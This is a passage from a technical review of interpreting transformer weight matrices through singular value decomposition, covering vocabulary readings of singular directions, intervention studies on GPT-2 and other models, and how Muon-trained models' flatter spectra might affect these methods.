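A plot of the weights' effective rank should also show the effective rank of the activations, the vectors that a layer produces on real text. A 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix has the maximum possible rank, but if its inputs vary equally in only 20 directions, its outputs also vary in only 20. Conversely, a matrix with a dominant singular direction can have varied outputs if its inputs rarely point along that direction. To measure the effective rank of the activations, one runs a fixed sample of text through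 each checkpoint, subtracts the mean activation (which can otherwise look like a dominant direction), and computes the effective rank of the resulting vectors. The sample needs many more tokens than the layer has dimensions, because 100 tokens can never give a rank above 100. If the effective rank of the weights falls while that of the activations stays the same, the layer's outputs on that text have not collapsed into fewer directions.

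## Observational evidence: reading singular directions as lists of words

Rank curves show how a matrix divides its strength among directions, but not what any direction does. To find that out from the weights alone, researchers list the vocabulary tokens whose scores a direction would raise most. In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, tried this on the GPT-2 models, and later studies have mostly followed their procedure.

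### From a singular vector to a word list

For an attention head, the procedure has five steps.

1. Multiply the head's output and value matrices to get the OV circuit $W_OW_V$.
2. Compute its SVD and pick an output direction $u_i$, usually one with a large singular value.
3. Multiply this direction by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The result, $W_Uu_i$, holds one score for each token in the vocabulary.
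4. Sort the tokens by score and read the top ten or twenty.
5. Do the same for $-u_i$.

The last step is necessary because flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the SVD doesn't determine which end of a direction is positive. Millidge and Black often found related themes at the two ends. In a GPT-2 medium head, one direction had words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. For an MLP, the same steps work on the input directions of the input matrix and the output directions of the output matrix, because both are vectors in the residual stream.

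When singular values are equal, the word lists depend on an arbitrary choice of singular directions. Suppose the tokens *fire*, *flame*, *snow* and *ice* have the unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0, 1), and a circuit writes along both axes with equal strength. The axes rotated by 45° are then just as valid a set of singular directions as the original axes.

| Token | Axis 1 | Axis 2 | Rotated 1 | Rotated 2 |
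|---|---|---|---|---|
| fire | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| flame | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.71 | −0.57 |
| snow | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| ice | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The original axes give a fire list and an ice list. After the rotation, one direction scores all four tokens equally, and a person might label it "temperature". The other contrasts ice with fire, much like the direction in GPT-2. All these lists are readable, so a readable list can't show that the model uses that direction rather than some rotation of it.

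### Readable directions in GPT-2

Millidge and Black worked mainly on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and heads of dimension 64. Their clearest examples come from OV circuits in the late layers. One head in block 22 seemed to deal with written culture. Its second direction corresponded to words about writing, the third and fourth to words about recordings, the fifth and sixth to words about journals and newspapers, and the seventh to words about social media. Another head in the same block had no overall theme, but its individual directions had themes such as cold, rain, dogs and the undead.

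For MLP matrices they also counted readable directions, first by hand and then with GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time.

| | Labels by hand | Labels by GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Matrices | MLP input matrices of GPT-2 medium | MLP input and output matrices of GPT-2 small, medium and large |
| Directions per matrix | 40 (960 in total) | 30 |
| Test for "readable" | Roughly 70–80% of the tokens share one theme | One prompt names a theme and a second prompt confirms it |
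| Readable share by rank | Low for the first direction, highest in the middle, then falling | About 70–80% throughout |
| Readable share by depth | Rises almost steadily | Rises noisily, often from 40–50% to 80–90% |

Millidge and Black found that 70–80% of the top 50 directions were readable in the later blocks. In the early layers most directions were unreadable, and many of the readable ones concerned punctuation, word fragments or parts of speech. Directions stopped giving readable lists at around rank 30 in the OV circuits and by about rank 100 in the MLPs. QK circuits never gave readable lists. Millidge and Black suspect this is because attention scores often depend on syntax or position, which a list of words can't express.

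The two labelling methods give conflicting results on rank, which Millidge and Black call a major inconsistency. GPT-3 may be the cause. It tended to give themes to meaningless lists, its answers changed with the examples in the prompt, and the checking prompt only partly corrected this. The hand labels also have a weakness, because the people who proposed the method judged the lists. The shares are therefore rough estimates. The rise with depth is more trustworthy because it appeared with both methods.

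As a control, Millidge and Black decomposed random Gaussian matrices and found no themes. This makes it unlikely that the unembedding matrix turns every direction into a readable list. A stricter control would rotate the top singular directions of a trained matrix among themselves and read the results. If the rotated directions were just as readable, the themes would belong to the subspace rather than to the individual singular vectors.

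### Near-equal values and the uninformative top direction

The first published plot of an OV spectrum used a logarithmic scale and included the numerically zero values beyond rank 64, which made the non-zero values all look alike. One reader took this to mean that the circuit was close to a projection, and objected that its singular vectors would then be arbitrary mixtures. Millidge and Black redrew the plot up to rank 64. The values fell roughly exponentially, with a steeper drop over the first few, and they replied that no two neighbouring values were close enough to cause this problem. MLP matrices had a power-law spectrum.

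Even spacing on a logarithmic scale doesn't fully answer the objection, because a direction's stability depends on the absolute gap between neighbouring singular values. If 64 singular values fell exponentially from 10 to 0.6, each would be about 4% below the one before, but the gap would shrink from 0.44 at the top to 0.03 at the bottom. A small perturbation would then mix neighbouring directions about sixteen times as much at the bottom as at the top. This may be partly why the weaker directions give fewer readable lists, although those directions may also matter less.

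The top direction is usually the most stable, but it is often the least informative. In GPT-2, the first direction of an attention head mostly had the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other. Davis Brown applied the SVD to the convolutional layers of image classifiers and reported that the top direction was again systematically less interpretable than the others. In a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, it tended to respond to fur or hair, a texture that many classes share.

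The measured spectra of models trained with Muon seem to have a few strong directions above a broad bulk. If those directions are as generic as in GPT-2, the directions most stable under small changes to the weights would be the least worth reading. The topical ones would lie further down, where smaller gaps between singular values make directions less stable. This prediction needs to be tested on OV circuits from matched runs.

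### Checking word lists against what heads do

A word list is more convincing when it agrees with a separate measurement. *Traveling Words* (2023) compared the themes of each OV circuit's input and output directions with the output tokens that the whole circuit produced for given input tokens. The two agreed for heads concerned with, for example, gender words, place names or jobs. Readability again depended on depth, with no readable head in layer 0 and one in layer 5. *Information Flow Routes* (2024) first identified heads that are active mainly on code or on non-English text. The top OV directions of the non-English heads listed tokens from several languages but not English.

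In a more demanding comparison, *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, on 10,000 prompts each that contradict a fact. For example, one prompt claims that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then asks for the official language. The researchers measured whether each head's output favoured the true answer or the one in the prompt, and split the results by the type of answer. They then read the OV directions of the most interesting heads as lists of words, and they show lists from six heads of Pythia-6.9B.

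| Head (layer, number) | Measured effect | Word list |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | Favours the true answer, except for organizations | Places and languages |
| 21, 7 | Favours the true answer for organizations | Food, clothing and hobbies |
| 24, 5 | Favours the prompt's answer for places and the true one for languages | English-speaking Commonwealth countries |
| 19, 31 | Favours the prompt's answer, except for organizations | Some United States geography, some materials |
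| 16, 17 | Favours the prompt's answer for organizations | Hard to read, no geography |
| 15, 17 | Favours the prompt's answer in general | Grammatical tokens |

The lists fit the measured effect well for heads (20, 18) and (24, 5), but only loosely for (19, 31). The list for (21, 7) would have misled a reader, because none of its words concern organizations. A general-purpose head such as (15, 17) should have a list without a theme, but so should a head that the method fails to read. Someone with only the word lists would have correctly guessed about half of the heads' roles.

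Even a correct topic leaves out whether the head promotes the words or suppresses them. When Campregher and colleagues strengthened the heads that favour true answers, the models also repeated true statements from the prompt less often, which suggests that these heads suppress copying in general. The algebra shows why a list can't reveal this. For an attended token with residual vector $x$, direction $i$ contributes

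$$\sigma_i\,(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$$

to what the head writes. The words at the top of $u_i$'s list gain when $v_i\cdot x$ is positive and lose when it is negative. A head that copies country names and a head that suppresses them can therefore have identical lists for $u_i$. To tell them apart, one has to read $v_i$ as well and check whether a token has the same sign on both sides.

Lists of words from different papers may describe different sides of a head, so comparing them requires checking each paper's notation. Campregher and colleagues write the circuit as $W_OW_V=USV$ and read the rows of $V$. If the model's vectors are columns, these rows are the directions the head reads from. In the row-vector convention that Millidge and Black use, the corresponding rows are the directions it writes to.

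### The output head

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applied the SVD to the output head. This matrix has one row per token, so its output directions already have one entry per token and can be read without further multiplication. Miyashita examined the top 30 directions in three models and scored each direction's coherence as the average cosine similarity between the matrix rows of its top 20 tokens.

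| Model | Largest singular value | Second largest | Ratio | Average coherence | Typical tokens in the most coherent directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.76 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 0.14 | Punctuation and function words |
| Gemma-2-2B | 409.66 | 107.16 | 3.82 | 0.39 | English words spelled with the old long s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 135.43 | 22.88 | 5.92 | 0.25 | Korean characters |

The word lists for other directions in GPT-OSS-120B contained software terms, words in capitals such as those in formal specifications, and Chinese characters. One direction in Gemma-2-2B gave adverbs such as "obviously" and "inevitably". Several directions in Qwen2.5-1.5B, both before and after instruction tuning, gave vocabulary that Miyashita considers unfit to print.

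The coherence scores are hard to interpret without the score for randomly chosen tokens, which Miyashita doesn't report. In Gemma-2-2B, the top direction holds about three times the energy of the next nineteen combined. If most rows share a component that strong, it raises the similarity between almost any two tokens. Miyashita also uses the lists to infer what the training data contained, for example that Gemma's developers used many digitized old books. But his search for faulty tokens found that thousands of hardly used tokens in Qwen2.5-1.5B had almost the same score, which he attributes to rows that all point the same way. Rows can thus be similar because their tokens often appeared together in training, or because they barely appeared at all.

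Some of the singular values are also nearly equal. In GPT-OSS-120B, the seventh to ninth are 6.48, 6.36 and 6.22, and the fourteenth and fifteenth are 5.42 and 5.40, although Miyashita describes that model's directions as well separated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the values at ranks 2 to 20 lie between 22.88 and 14.31. After instruction tuning, the model's second direction changed from brackets to words in several languages, and Miyashita concludes that training had given the direction a new role. With singular values this close, a modest change to the matrix could also have mixed or reordered the directions. Comparing the subspaces before and after tuning would distinguish these explanations.

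In Gemma-2-2B, the top-fifteen lists for the first, fifth and sixth directions all show words with the long s, although the three directions are orthogonal. The directions can differ only in their scores for other tokens, so even a clear list describes a small part of a direction with 256,000 entries.

Output-head readings should be less exposed to Muon than OV readings, because most Muon recipes still train this matrix with AdamW, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also describes. Kimi K3 may be an exception, however, and under any recipe the output head learns from the layers below it. For one token position, the gradient of the output head is

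$$(p-y)\,h^\top,$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ is the final hidden vector. If Muon changes which directions $h$ varies in, the head's singular directions will change too.

The output head also affects every other word list, because hidden-layer directions are read through it. In Gemma-2-2B, the head's top direction contributes almost four times as much to a random unit vector's scores as the second direction does. A list of frequent words or odd spellings for an internal direction may therefore reflect the output head more than the matrix under study. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that normalizing the unembedding vectors reduces the weight of less interpretable tokens.

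### How much a readable list proves

Reading an internal direction as a list of words assumes that the residual stream uses the same coordinates in the middle of the model as at the end. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this assumption as the main limitation of projecting onto the vocabulary. The assumption fails in early layers. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) compared the word scores of MLP output directions in Gemma-2-2B with the changes in the model's token scores when they added those directions to the residual stream. The rank correlation was about zero in the first six layers and 0.91 in the last. An early direction with no readable word list may still do something important that the output vocabulary can't express.

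Readable themes can also come from word statistics. A commenter on the GPT-2 work pointed to latent semantic analysis, an old information retrieval technique that takes the SVD of a table of word counts per document. Its directions often have clear themes, although no language model is involved. Another commenter noted that an SVD returns at most as many directions as the rank of the matrix. If a head handles more features than that, its singular vectors must blend several of them. A direction can therefore produce a good list of words even if the model never uses that direction as a unit.

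Directions can also be labeled automatically from the text that activates them. This method doesn't use the vocabulary, so it also works for QK circuits. In *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to the top three query, key and value directions of every head in Llama 3.2-1B. A language model described the text that activates each direction, and each description was scored on how well it predicted which passages activate that direction. In one head in layer 11, the second query direction responded to festivals and the second key direction to months and holidays, with scores of 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. Many other directions scored zero. Cho and colleagues do not count high scores as evidence that the directions are meaningful, because earlier work obtained plausible descriptions even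 for random features. They rely instead on an ablation, in which deleting one direction weakened the predicted attention.

Two kinds of vocabulary reading don't depend on individual singular directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues project each token's unembedding vector $e_t$ onto the whole subspace of a head and rank tokens by the length $\|Pe_t\|$. Rotating the singular vectors within the subspace leaves the projection $P$ unchanged, so the method works even when the spectrum is flat. But each head gets only one list, which can't separate its functions. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) describes the other method, reading the OV circuit's full table of input and output tokens, which has 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

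### The optimizers behind these models

Neither Campregher and colleagues nor Miyashita say which optimizers were used to train the models they studied. Most of the models were released before Jordan and colleagues published Muon in late 2024, so they weren't trained with it.

| Model | Word lists or labels from | Released | Trained with Muon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 family | Millidge and Black | 2019 | No |
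| Pythia-6.9B | Campregher and colleagues | 2023 | No |
| Gemma-2-2B | Miyashita; Manvi and Tajreen | Mid-2024 | No |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Cho and colleagues | September 2024 | No |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Miyashita | September 2024 | No |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Miyashita | 2025 | Possible |

The models in the first five rows of the table predate Muon, but that doesn't establish that their developers used Adam. GPT-OSS-120B is the only model recent enough for Muon, and Miyashita read only its output head, which a Muon recipe would most likely have left to AdamW. So none of these word lists for OV or MLP directions comes from a model trained with Muon.

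Closing that gap would take little compute, since vocabulary readings need only the weights and the tokenizer, and the checkpoints from Ndubuaku and colleagues would supply the matched runs. A fair comparison would mix the lists from both optimizers with lists from rotated directions and not tell the labelers where each list came from.

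## Interventional evidence: removing, patching and steering singular directions

A word list shows what a direction would do to the output if the model used it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the direction inside the running model and measure the effect. Removal sets the direction's singular value to zero. Patching replaces the amount of the direction produced by one prompt with the amount produced by another. Steering adds a chosen multiple of the direction to the residual stream.

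Direction $i$ of an OV circuit writes $\sigma_i(v_i\cdot x)\,u_i$, so its effect depends on the singular value, on how far the input points along $v_i$, and on how strongly later layers respond to $u_i$. The spectrum contains only the singular values. Some methods select the directions with the largest singular values, while others select the directions that most alter the model's attention or predictions when changed. When all singular values are nearly equal, only the second kind of method can still separate the directions.

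### The directions that matter are often not the largest

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied how attention heads in GPT-2 small pass information to each other, mainly on the indirect object identification task. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already mapped the heads involved. Duplicate-token heads detect that a name has occurred before, inhibition heads pass on that signal, and mover heads copy the other name.

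To find the directions that link these heads, Merullo and colleagues took the Composition Score of Elhage and colleagues and applied it to one rank-one piece of the earlier head's circuit at a time. If $M$ is the circuit of the later head and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of a matrix's energy, the score of one piece is

$$\frac{\|M\,\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top\|_F}{\|M\|_F\,\|\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top\|_F}=\frac{\|Mu_i\|}{\|M\|_F}.$$

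The singular value cancels, so a piece's score does not depend on its size. When the researchers scored whole circuits, pairs of heads with a known connection did not reliably score higher than random pairs. When they scored the pieces individually, one direction of inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) scored five standard deviations above the average for that head's directions.

They then measured how removing these directions changed the inhibition score, which is the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the best-scoring direction from a single inhibition head usually lowered the score by 7–14%, although head 7.3 showed little effect. When they kept only the best-scoring direction of each inhibition head, the score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only the direction with the largest singular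 value, it fell to 0.04, so selecting directions by singular value would have missed almost all of the effect in this circuit.

Ahmad and colleagues searched for important directions in GPT-2 small without starting from a known circuit. They froze the model and scaled every singular direction in every head and MLP by its own mask, a number between 0 and 1. They trained the masks to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, with a penalty that pushed as many masks as possible towards zero. This method selects directions by their effect on the predictions, without using the singular values directly.

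The two studies singled out directions from many parts of the spectrum. Each circuit has 64 nonzero singular values, or 65 for an OV circuit with its bias terms included.

| Study | Head and circuit | Rank by singular value | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | 8.10, OV | 2 | Which of two names to avoid |
| Merullo and colleagues | 8.6, OV | 3 | Which of two names to avoid |
| Merullo and colleagues | 7.9, OV | 7 | Which of two names to avoid |
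| Merullo and colleagues | 3.0, OV | 2 and 3 | Repeated tokens |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 10.9, OV | 1 | Feminine pronouns |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 11.8, OV | 7 | Masculine pronouns |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 9.6, QK | 28 | Names |
| Ahmad and colleagues | 9.1, QK | 3 and 31 | The year in a date comparison |

Most of the OV directions rank in the top seven, so a generous cutoff by singular value would keep them but drop the QK directions at ranks 28 and 31. In several heads, the top QK direction was generic, giving a very high score to the first token of any prompt. In head 9.6, the top QK direction had a mask of 0.53, compared with 0.97 for the direction at rank 28.

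A direction with a low mask may still have a function. In head 9.1, the direction at rank 26 gave the year its highest score in 91% of prompts, yet its mask was almost zero. Several directions in that head attend to the year, and the penalty on masks can remove any that the others make redundant. The evidence for some proposed roles is also weak. Ahmad and colleagues describe a direction in head 10.0 as biased towards the indirect object, but it preferred the correct name in only 54–59% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance.

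### Why removal and patching can disagree

The clearest case of a large direction with little effect is in a pronoun task, where GPT-2 small completes a sentence about David or Mary with "he" or "she". The top OV direction of head 11.7 has a singular value of 22.07, and its word list contains "her", "herself" and "She", but its mask was 0.000013. Ahmad and colleagues found that inputs excited it by nearly the same amount on average for prompts about men (0.755) and women (0.774).

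Multiplying the average activation by the singular value gives what the head writes along this direction, 16.7 for one kind of prompt and 17.1 for the other, a difference of 0.4. The top direction of head 10.9 has a singular value of only 9.15, but its average activation changes from −0.273 to 0.652 between the two kinds of prompt. What the head writes along it therefore differs by 8.5, about twenty times as much.

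Removing the direction in head 11.7 would subtract a large, nearly constant vector that later layers depend on, which could do great damage. Patching it between a prompt about a man and one about a woman would change almost nothing. For OV and MLP matrices, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the masked part with activations from a slightly altered prompt, so their masks measure what distinguishes the two prompts. For QK circuits, they scaled the directions down without a replacement, which is closer to removal. Setting singular values to zero will tend to make the largest directions look important even when they act like a fixed bias.

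### Steering along a direction

Merullo and colleagues also replaced the whole output of an inhibition head with a multiple of one singular direction. Scaling the rank-2 direction in head 8.10 one way made the mover head avoid whichever name came first, and scaling it the other way made the mover head avoid whichever came second. The effect didn't depend on what the names were, so a word list would probably have missed it.

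Patching this kind of direction can mislead if the patch activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues had argued. Merullo and colleagues therefore patched the inhibition directions between prompts with small differences and used two measures from that critique. The patch removed 97.5% of the difference between the scores of the two names, and the model switched its answer as intended in 35% of cases (the interchange accuracy). These directions, which were found from the weights, came fairly close to a direction that Makelov and colleagues had optimized for the task, which reached 111.5% and 45.1%. A baseline of Makelov and colleagues had reached −8% and 0%.

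The same directions affected a different task, in which each prompt listed several items to buy, then all but one of them, and the model had to name the missing item. Setting three inhibition directions (ranks 3 and 11 in head 8.6 and rank 7 in head 7.9) to values that depended on the position of the correct answer raised accuracy for three items from 64% to 86%. With eight items, accuracy reached about 51%, the level the unmodified model reached with four. The intervention isn't a practical repair because it requires knowing the answer's position, but it shows that the mover head uses these three dimensions to choose among items.

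They found no such direction for the link between a previous-token head and an induction head. That link may use many directions at once. If so, a score for the whole subspace would detect it better than scores for single directions.

Ahmad and colleagues steered the model's pronoun predictions by replacing the activation of each gender direction with its average for the opposite gender. With the model's original singular values, 83.5% of "he" predictions became "she", but only 4.7% of "she" predictions became "he". Doubling the singular values raised these shares to 100% and 67%, and multiplying them by five raised the second share to 100%. The paper's claim of perfect control therefore depends on amplifying the singular values.

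At twenty times the original strength, the average difference between the two pronouns' scores moved from about +2.5 to −42, far outside its normal range. The researchers also added the change to the final residual stream, just before the output head, where adding enough of any vector whose word list contains "she" will raise the score of "she". Only the results at the natural strength show how much the model relies on these directions, and the effect there is strong for one pronoun and weak for the other.

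### How few directions a task needs

Ahmad and colleagues found that the masks could switch off most directions with a moderate change in the model's predictions. They measured this change by KL divergence, which is zero when the masked and original models make identical predictions.

| Task | Directions switched off | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked and full | Predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
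| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 and 0.79 | 77% |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 and 0.77 | 86% |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | Not reported | 33% |

In the last task, the model completes the end year of an event and must choose a year after the start year. Many years are correct, so the masked model can easily give a different one, but a change in two thirds of the predictions is hard to reconcile with a "minimal impact on performance". The result is more convincing for the other tasks. Ahmad and colleagues also report that the selected directions reproduced the predictions much better than the largest directions or a random baseline did. The method fits about 37,000 masks on training sets of one or two thousand prompts, so a different run might select different directions with similar results.

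Franco and colleagues select directions separately for each prompt. Their method starts with one head attending to one token and finds the earlier components that caused this. Each candidate pairs an earlier component with a singular direction of the head's QK circuit, which gives about 9,000 candidates (144 sources times 64 directions) for a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small. The method estimates how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, removes the strongest, recomputes the weight, and repeats until the weight drops below a threshold. It then traces the sources of the removed signals in the same way.

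The size of a singular value is only one factor in a candidate's contribution. The resulting circuits are much smaller than those from the group's earlier method, which chose directions and components independently and used a linear approximation of attention. For indirect object identification, the average circuit shrank from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2-2B. Most signals used a single singular direction, which is good evidence that singular directions are natural units in these heads, since a signal in arbitrary coordinates would normally spread over many. However, the stopping rule favours low counts, because removing one strong direction can cross the threshold even if the rest of the signal lies in other directions.

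Removing selected signals often measurably changed performance on the indirect object task, even though the residual stream's cosine similarity to the original stayed close to 0.99. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal and tested whether the description could be used to identify the texts that activate the signal. By their statistical test, 63% of signals had a useful description in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2-2B.

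The circuits also depended on the prompt. In GPT-2 small, they fell into groups according to the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M according to smaller changes in wording. When the researchers translated the task into other languages, many of the same heads took part but often received different signals. A head's singular values are the same for every prompt, so ranking its directions by singular value could not reveal these differences.

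Xue and Andrzejak (2026), in *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, apply the same selection by effect to MLPs. They split the projection matrices of GPT-2's MLPs into what they call detector-effector units. In each unit, one singular vector responds to a pattern in the input and determines how strongly the layer writes the paired vector. Their Subspace Contribution Analysis estimates how much each unit contributes directly to a prediction. They report that it identified the dominant pathways in the GPT-2 family orders of magnitude faster than methods that first train a separate network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to find features.

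Ranking units by contribution doesn't require the most important ones to have the largest singular values, but the units must be well defined, which depends on the gaps between singular values. A direct contribution also leaves out a unit's effects through later layers. This omission matters most for early layers, because more layers process their outputs.

### Whole matrices, column blocks and real inputs

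The largest singular directions of a matrix produce most of its output only if its inputs are about equally strong in every direction, which real inputs are not. Manvi and Tajreen examined this problem in Gemma-2-2B by cutting each weight matrix into blocks of neighbouring columns and decomposing each block separately, a method they call tiled SVD. For the MLP output matrix, they used blocks of 512 columns by default and kept the top two directions from each of the 18 blocks. They compared these 36 directions with 36 from the SVD of the whole matrix.

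The energy lift of each direction is its share of the energy that the layer writes for real tokens, minus the share of a random direction.

| Layer | MLP output, blocks | MLP output, whole matrix | Attention output, blocks | Attention output, whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.192 | 0.080 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.383 | 0.102 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 0.055 |

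In layer 0, the MLP's block directions scored about ten times as high as its whole-matrix directions. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single decomposition summarizes the layer's output poorly.

The measure favours blocks, however. The lift appears to be an average over all directions in the set, and the output directions of a whole matrix are orthogonal. Their shares of any token's energy can add up to at most 1, so 36 of them can't average more than 0.028. Directions from different blocks needn't be orthogonal, so several can account for the same energy. A block average of 0.126 would add up to 4.5 over 36 directions, which is possible only if many of them point in similar directions. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the blocks jointly explain ten times as much output. Manvi and Tajreen measured joint coverage, but compared the block directions only with random ones.

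The criteria for success were also lenient, and all 182 combinations of matrix type and layer passed. Block directions had to beat random directions by only 0.005, or by 0.002 for some matrices. The steering test, applied to the two matrices that write to the residual stream, required a rank correlation of 0.05 between predicted and measured changes in token scores, or an overlap in the top twenty tokens, for which two shared tokens were enough. The first six layers were exempt. For each matrix, the software tried several block widths and kept the best passing result. The study covers one model and 16,384 tokens of Wikipedia text, which the authors acknowledge as limits.

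The general concern about inputs is sound, and it matters more when the spectrum is flat. An orthogonal matrix only rotates its inputs, so its strongest output directions are the strongest input directions after rotation. Its singular values are all equal and don't affect which directions are strongest. *SVD-Attention* (2026) starts from the same concern for QK circuits and examines whether real inputs use all of a head's singular directions or whether some could be removed.

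### A random-matrix baseline

Selection by size needs a definition of large. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, used random matrices as the reference. According to the Marchenko–Pastur law, if a large $m\times n$ matrix with $m\le n$ has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, nearly all its singular values lie between

$$s(\sqrt n-\sqrt m)\quad\text{and}\quad s(\sqrt n+\sqrt m).$$

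For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero. For a matrix four times as long as it is wide, the usual shape in an MLP, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 times $s\sqrt n$. Singular values outside these limits suggest that training has changed the matrix in a way random entries can't explain.

Staats and colleagues examined BERT, a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and Llama 3.1 8B. The query, key and value matrices mostly had singular values above the random range, while the attention output matrices stayed close to it. Some MLP matrices had outliers at both ends. To check that the outliers were meaningful, they compared each input singular direction with the principal directions of the layer's real inputs. In one BERT layer, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much smaller in between. In Pythia, the overlap at the lower end appeared only late in pretraining.

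They then ranked each matrix's singular directions by singular value, split them into ten equal groups, and deleted one group at a time from all matrices of a given type in Pythia. Deleting the top tenth always did the most damage. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting groups with smaller singular values did less damage. In the MLP matrices, however, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting some of the middle groups.

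These groups contain equal numbers of directions but very different amounts of energy. Even in a random square matrix, the top tenth holds about 31% of the energy and the bottom tenth less than 0.1%. In a random matrix with the proportions of an MLP, the bottom tenth holds about 3%. We should therefore expect a larger effect at the top even without learned structure, and some of that effect may come from nearly constant contributions like the one in head 11.7. The result at the bottom is more informative because a group with less energy did more damage than groups with more.

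An experiment with BERT by Staats and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning makes the small singular directions important. When they deleted the smallest tenth before fine-tuning the model on yes-or-no questions, accuracy stayed within the variation between five seeds. When they deleted the same tenth after fine-tuning, accuracy fell sharply. They use this result to reconcile earlier studies that disagreed about whether small singular values matter. They also warn that compressing a model after safety training could undo that training, though this is an extrapolation from question answering, the only task they tested.

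The random baseline would be less reliable for a model trained with Muon. In the simplified layer that Wang and colleagues analysed, Muon's weights end up close to orthogonal, so all the singular values are near the middle of the Marchenko–Pastur range. A search for outliers would find nothing, although the matrix consists entirely of learned facts, so the absence of outliers no longer shows that a matrix has learned little. The bulk may also differ from the random curve only because of the optimizer, since the Marchenko–Pastur law assumes independent entries and Muon's updates don't have them. Outliers at the top should still indicate directions that the updates pushed consistently.

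### What should carry over to a flatter spectrum

Every model in these studies predates Muon's release, so what follows is inference from how the methods work.

| Study | Choice of directions | Dependence on the order of singular values | Expected to carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | Match with a later head's circuit | None | Connections between heads, but perhaps not one direction per connection |
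| Ahmad and colleagues | Learned masks | None | The masking procedure, but not necessarily the small number of directions |
| Franco and colleagues | Effect on an attention weight | Indirect, through each contribution | Attribution of attention to earlier components |
| Xue and Andrzejak | Contribution to a prediction | Indirect, through each contribution | The contribution measure, where the units are stable |
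| Manvi and Tajreen | Largest values within each block | Direct | Little without clear gaps inside the blocks |
| Staats and colleagues | Position in the spectrum, compared with random matrices | Direct | Large outliers, but not the random baseline for the bulk |

Selecting directions by their effect is valid for any matrix, because one can remove, patch or steer along any direction and measure what changes. But the result may need a different interpretation when a circuit is flat, because its singular directions are then arbitrary. Suppose a head has 64 equal singular values and a task uses one input direction and the matching output direction. If the SVD happens to return that pair, removing it deletes the head's whole contribution to the task. If the SVD instead rotates that pair and another by 45° into each other, removing either rotated pair deletes half. In a randomly rotated basis,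 each of the 64 removals deletes 1/64 on average.

Merullo and colleagues typically saw effects of at most 14% from removing one direction. Spread evenly over 64 directions, an effect of that size would shrink to about 0.2% per direction, and a researcher could conclude that the head has no specialized channel when it has exactly one. Composition scores would also fall if the earlier head's OV circuit were flat, because the match would be spread over many pieces. A flat circuit in the later head would lower the scores less. If all 64 nonzero singular values of $M$ are equal, a direction that the later head reads completely still scores 0.125, while a random direction in GPT-2 small scores about 0.036, with a standard deviation of 0.003.

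Measured Muon spectra are less extreme than this example, and their strongest directions should not mix much if clear gaps separate their singular values. In that case, the directions at ranks 2 and 3 in the inhibition heads might remain distinct, while those at ranks 28 and 31 in the QK circuits would more likely lie in the bulk and mix with their neighbours.

Training one set of masks on the singular directions and another on a random rotation of them could measure how much the singular basis itself contributes. If the singular directions are the model's own units, the masks on them should reproduce its behaviour with far fewer active directions. If both sets need about the same number, the compact circuits of Ahmad and colleagues are due more to the flexibility of 37,000 masks than to the SVD. Repeating the comparison on matched models trained with and without Muon would also show whether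 Muon changes the result.

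## Experiments on what Muon-trained models learn

Interventions show how one model uses its singular directions, but not why a model trained with Muon might use them differently. A network trained with Muon may learn the same computation as it would with another optimizer, but spread more evenly over its weights. Researchers would then find familiar mechanisms in larger or more numerous pieces. Or the network may learn a different computation, in which case even a perfect interpretability method would find different content. The experiments on this question use small networks, often with a simplified version of Muon, and most compare it with plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

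### The order in which directions grow

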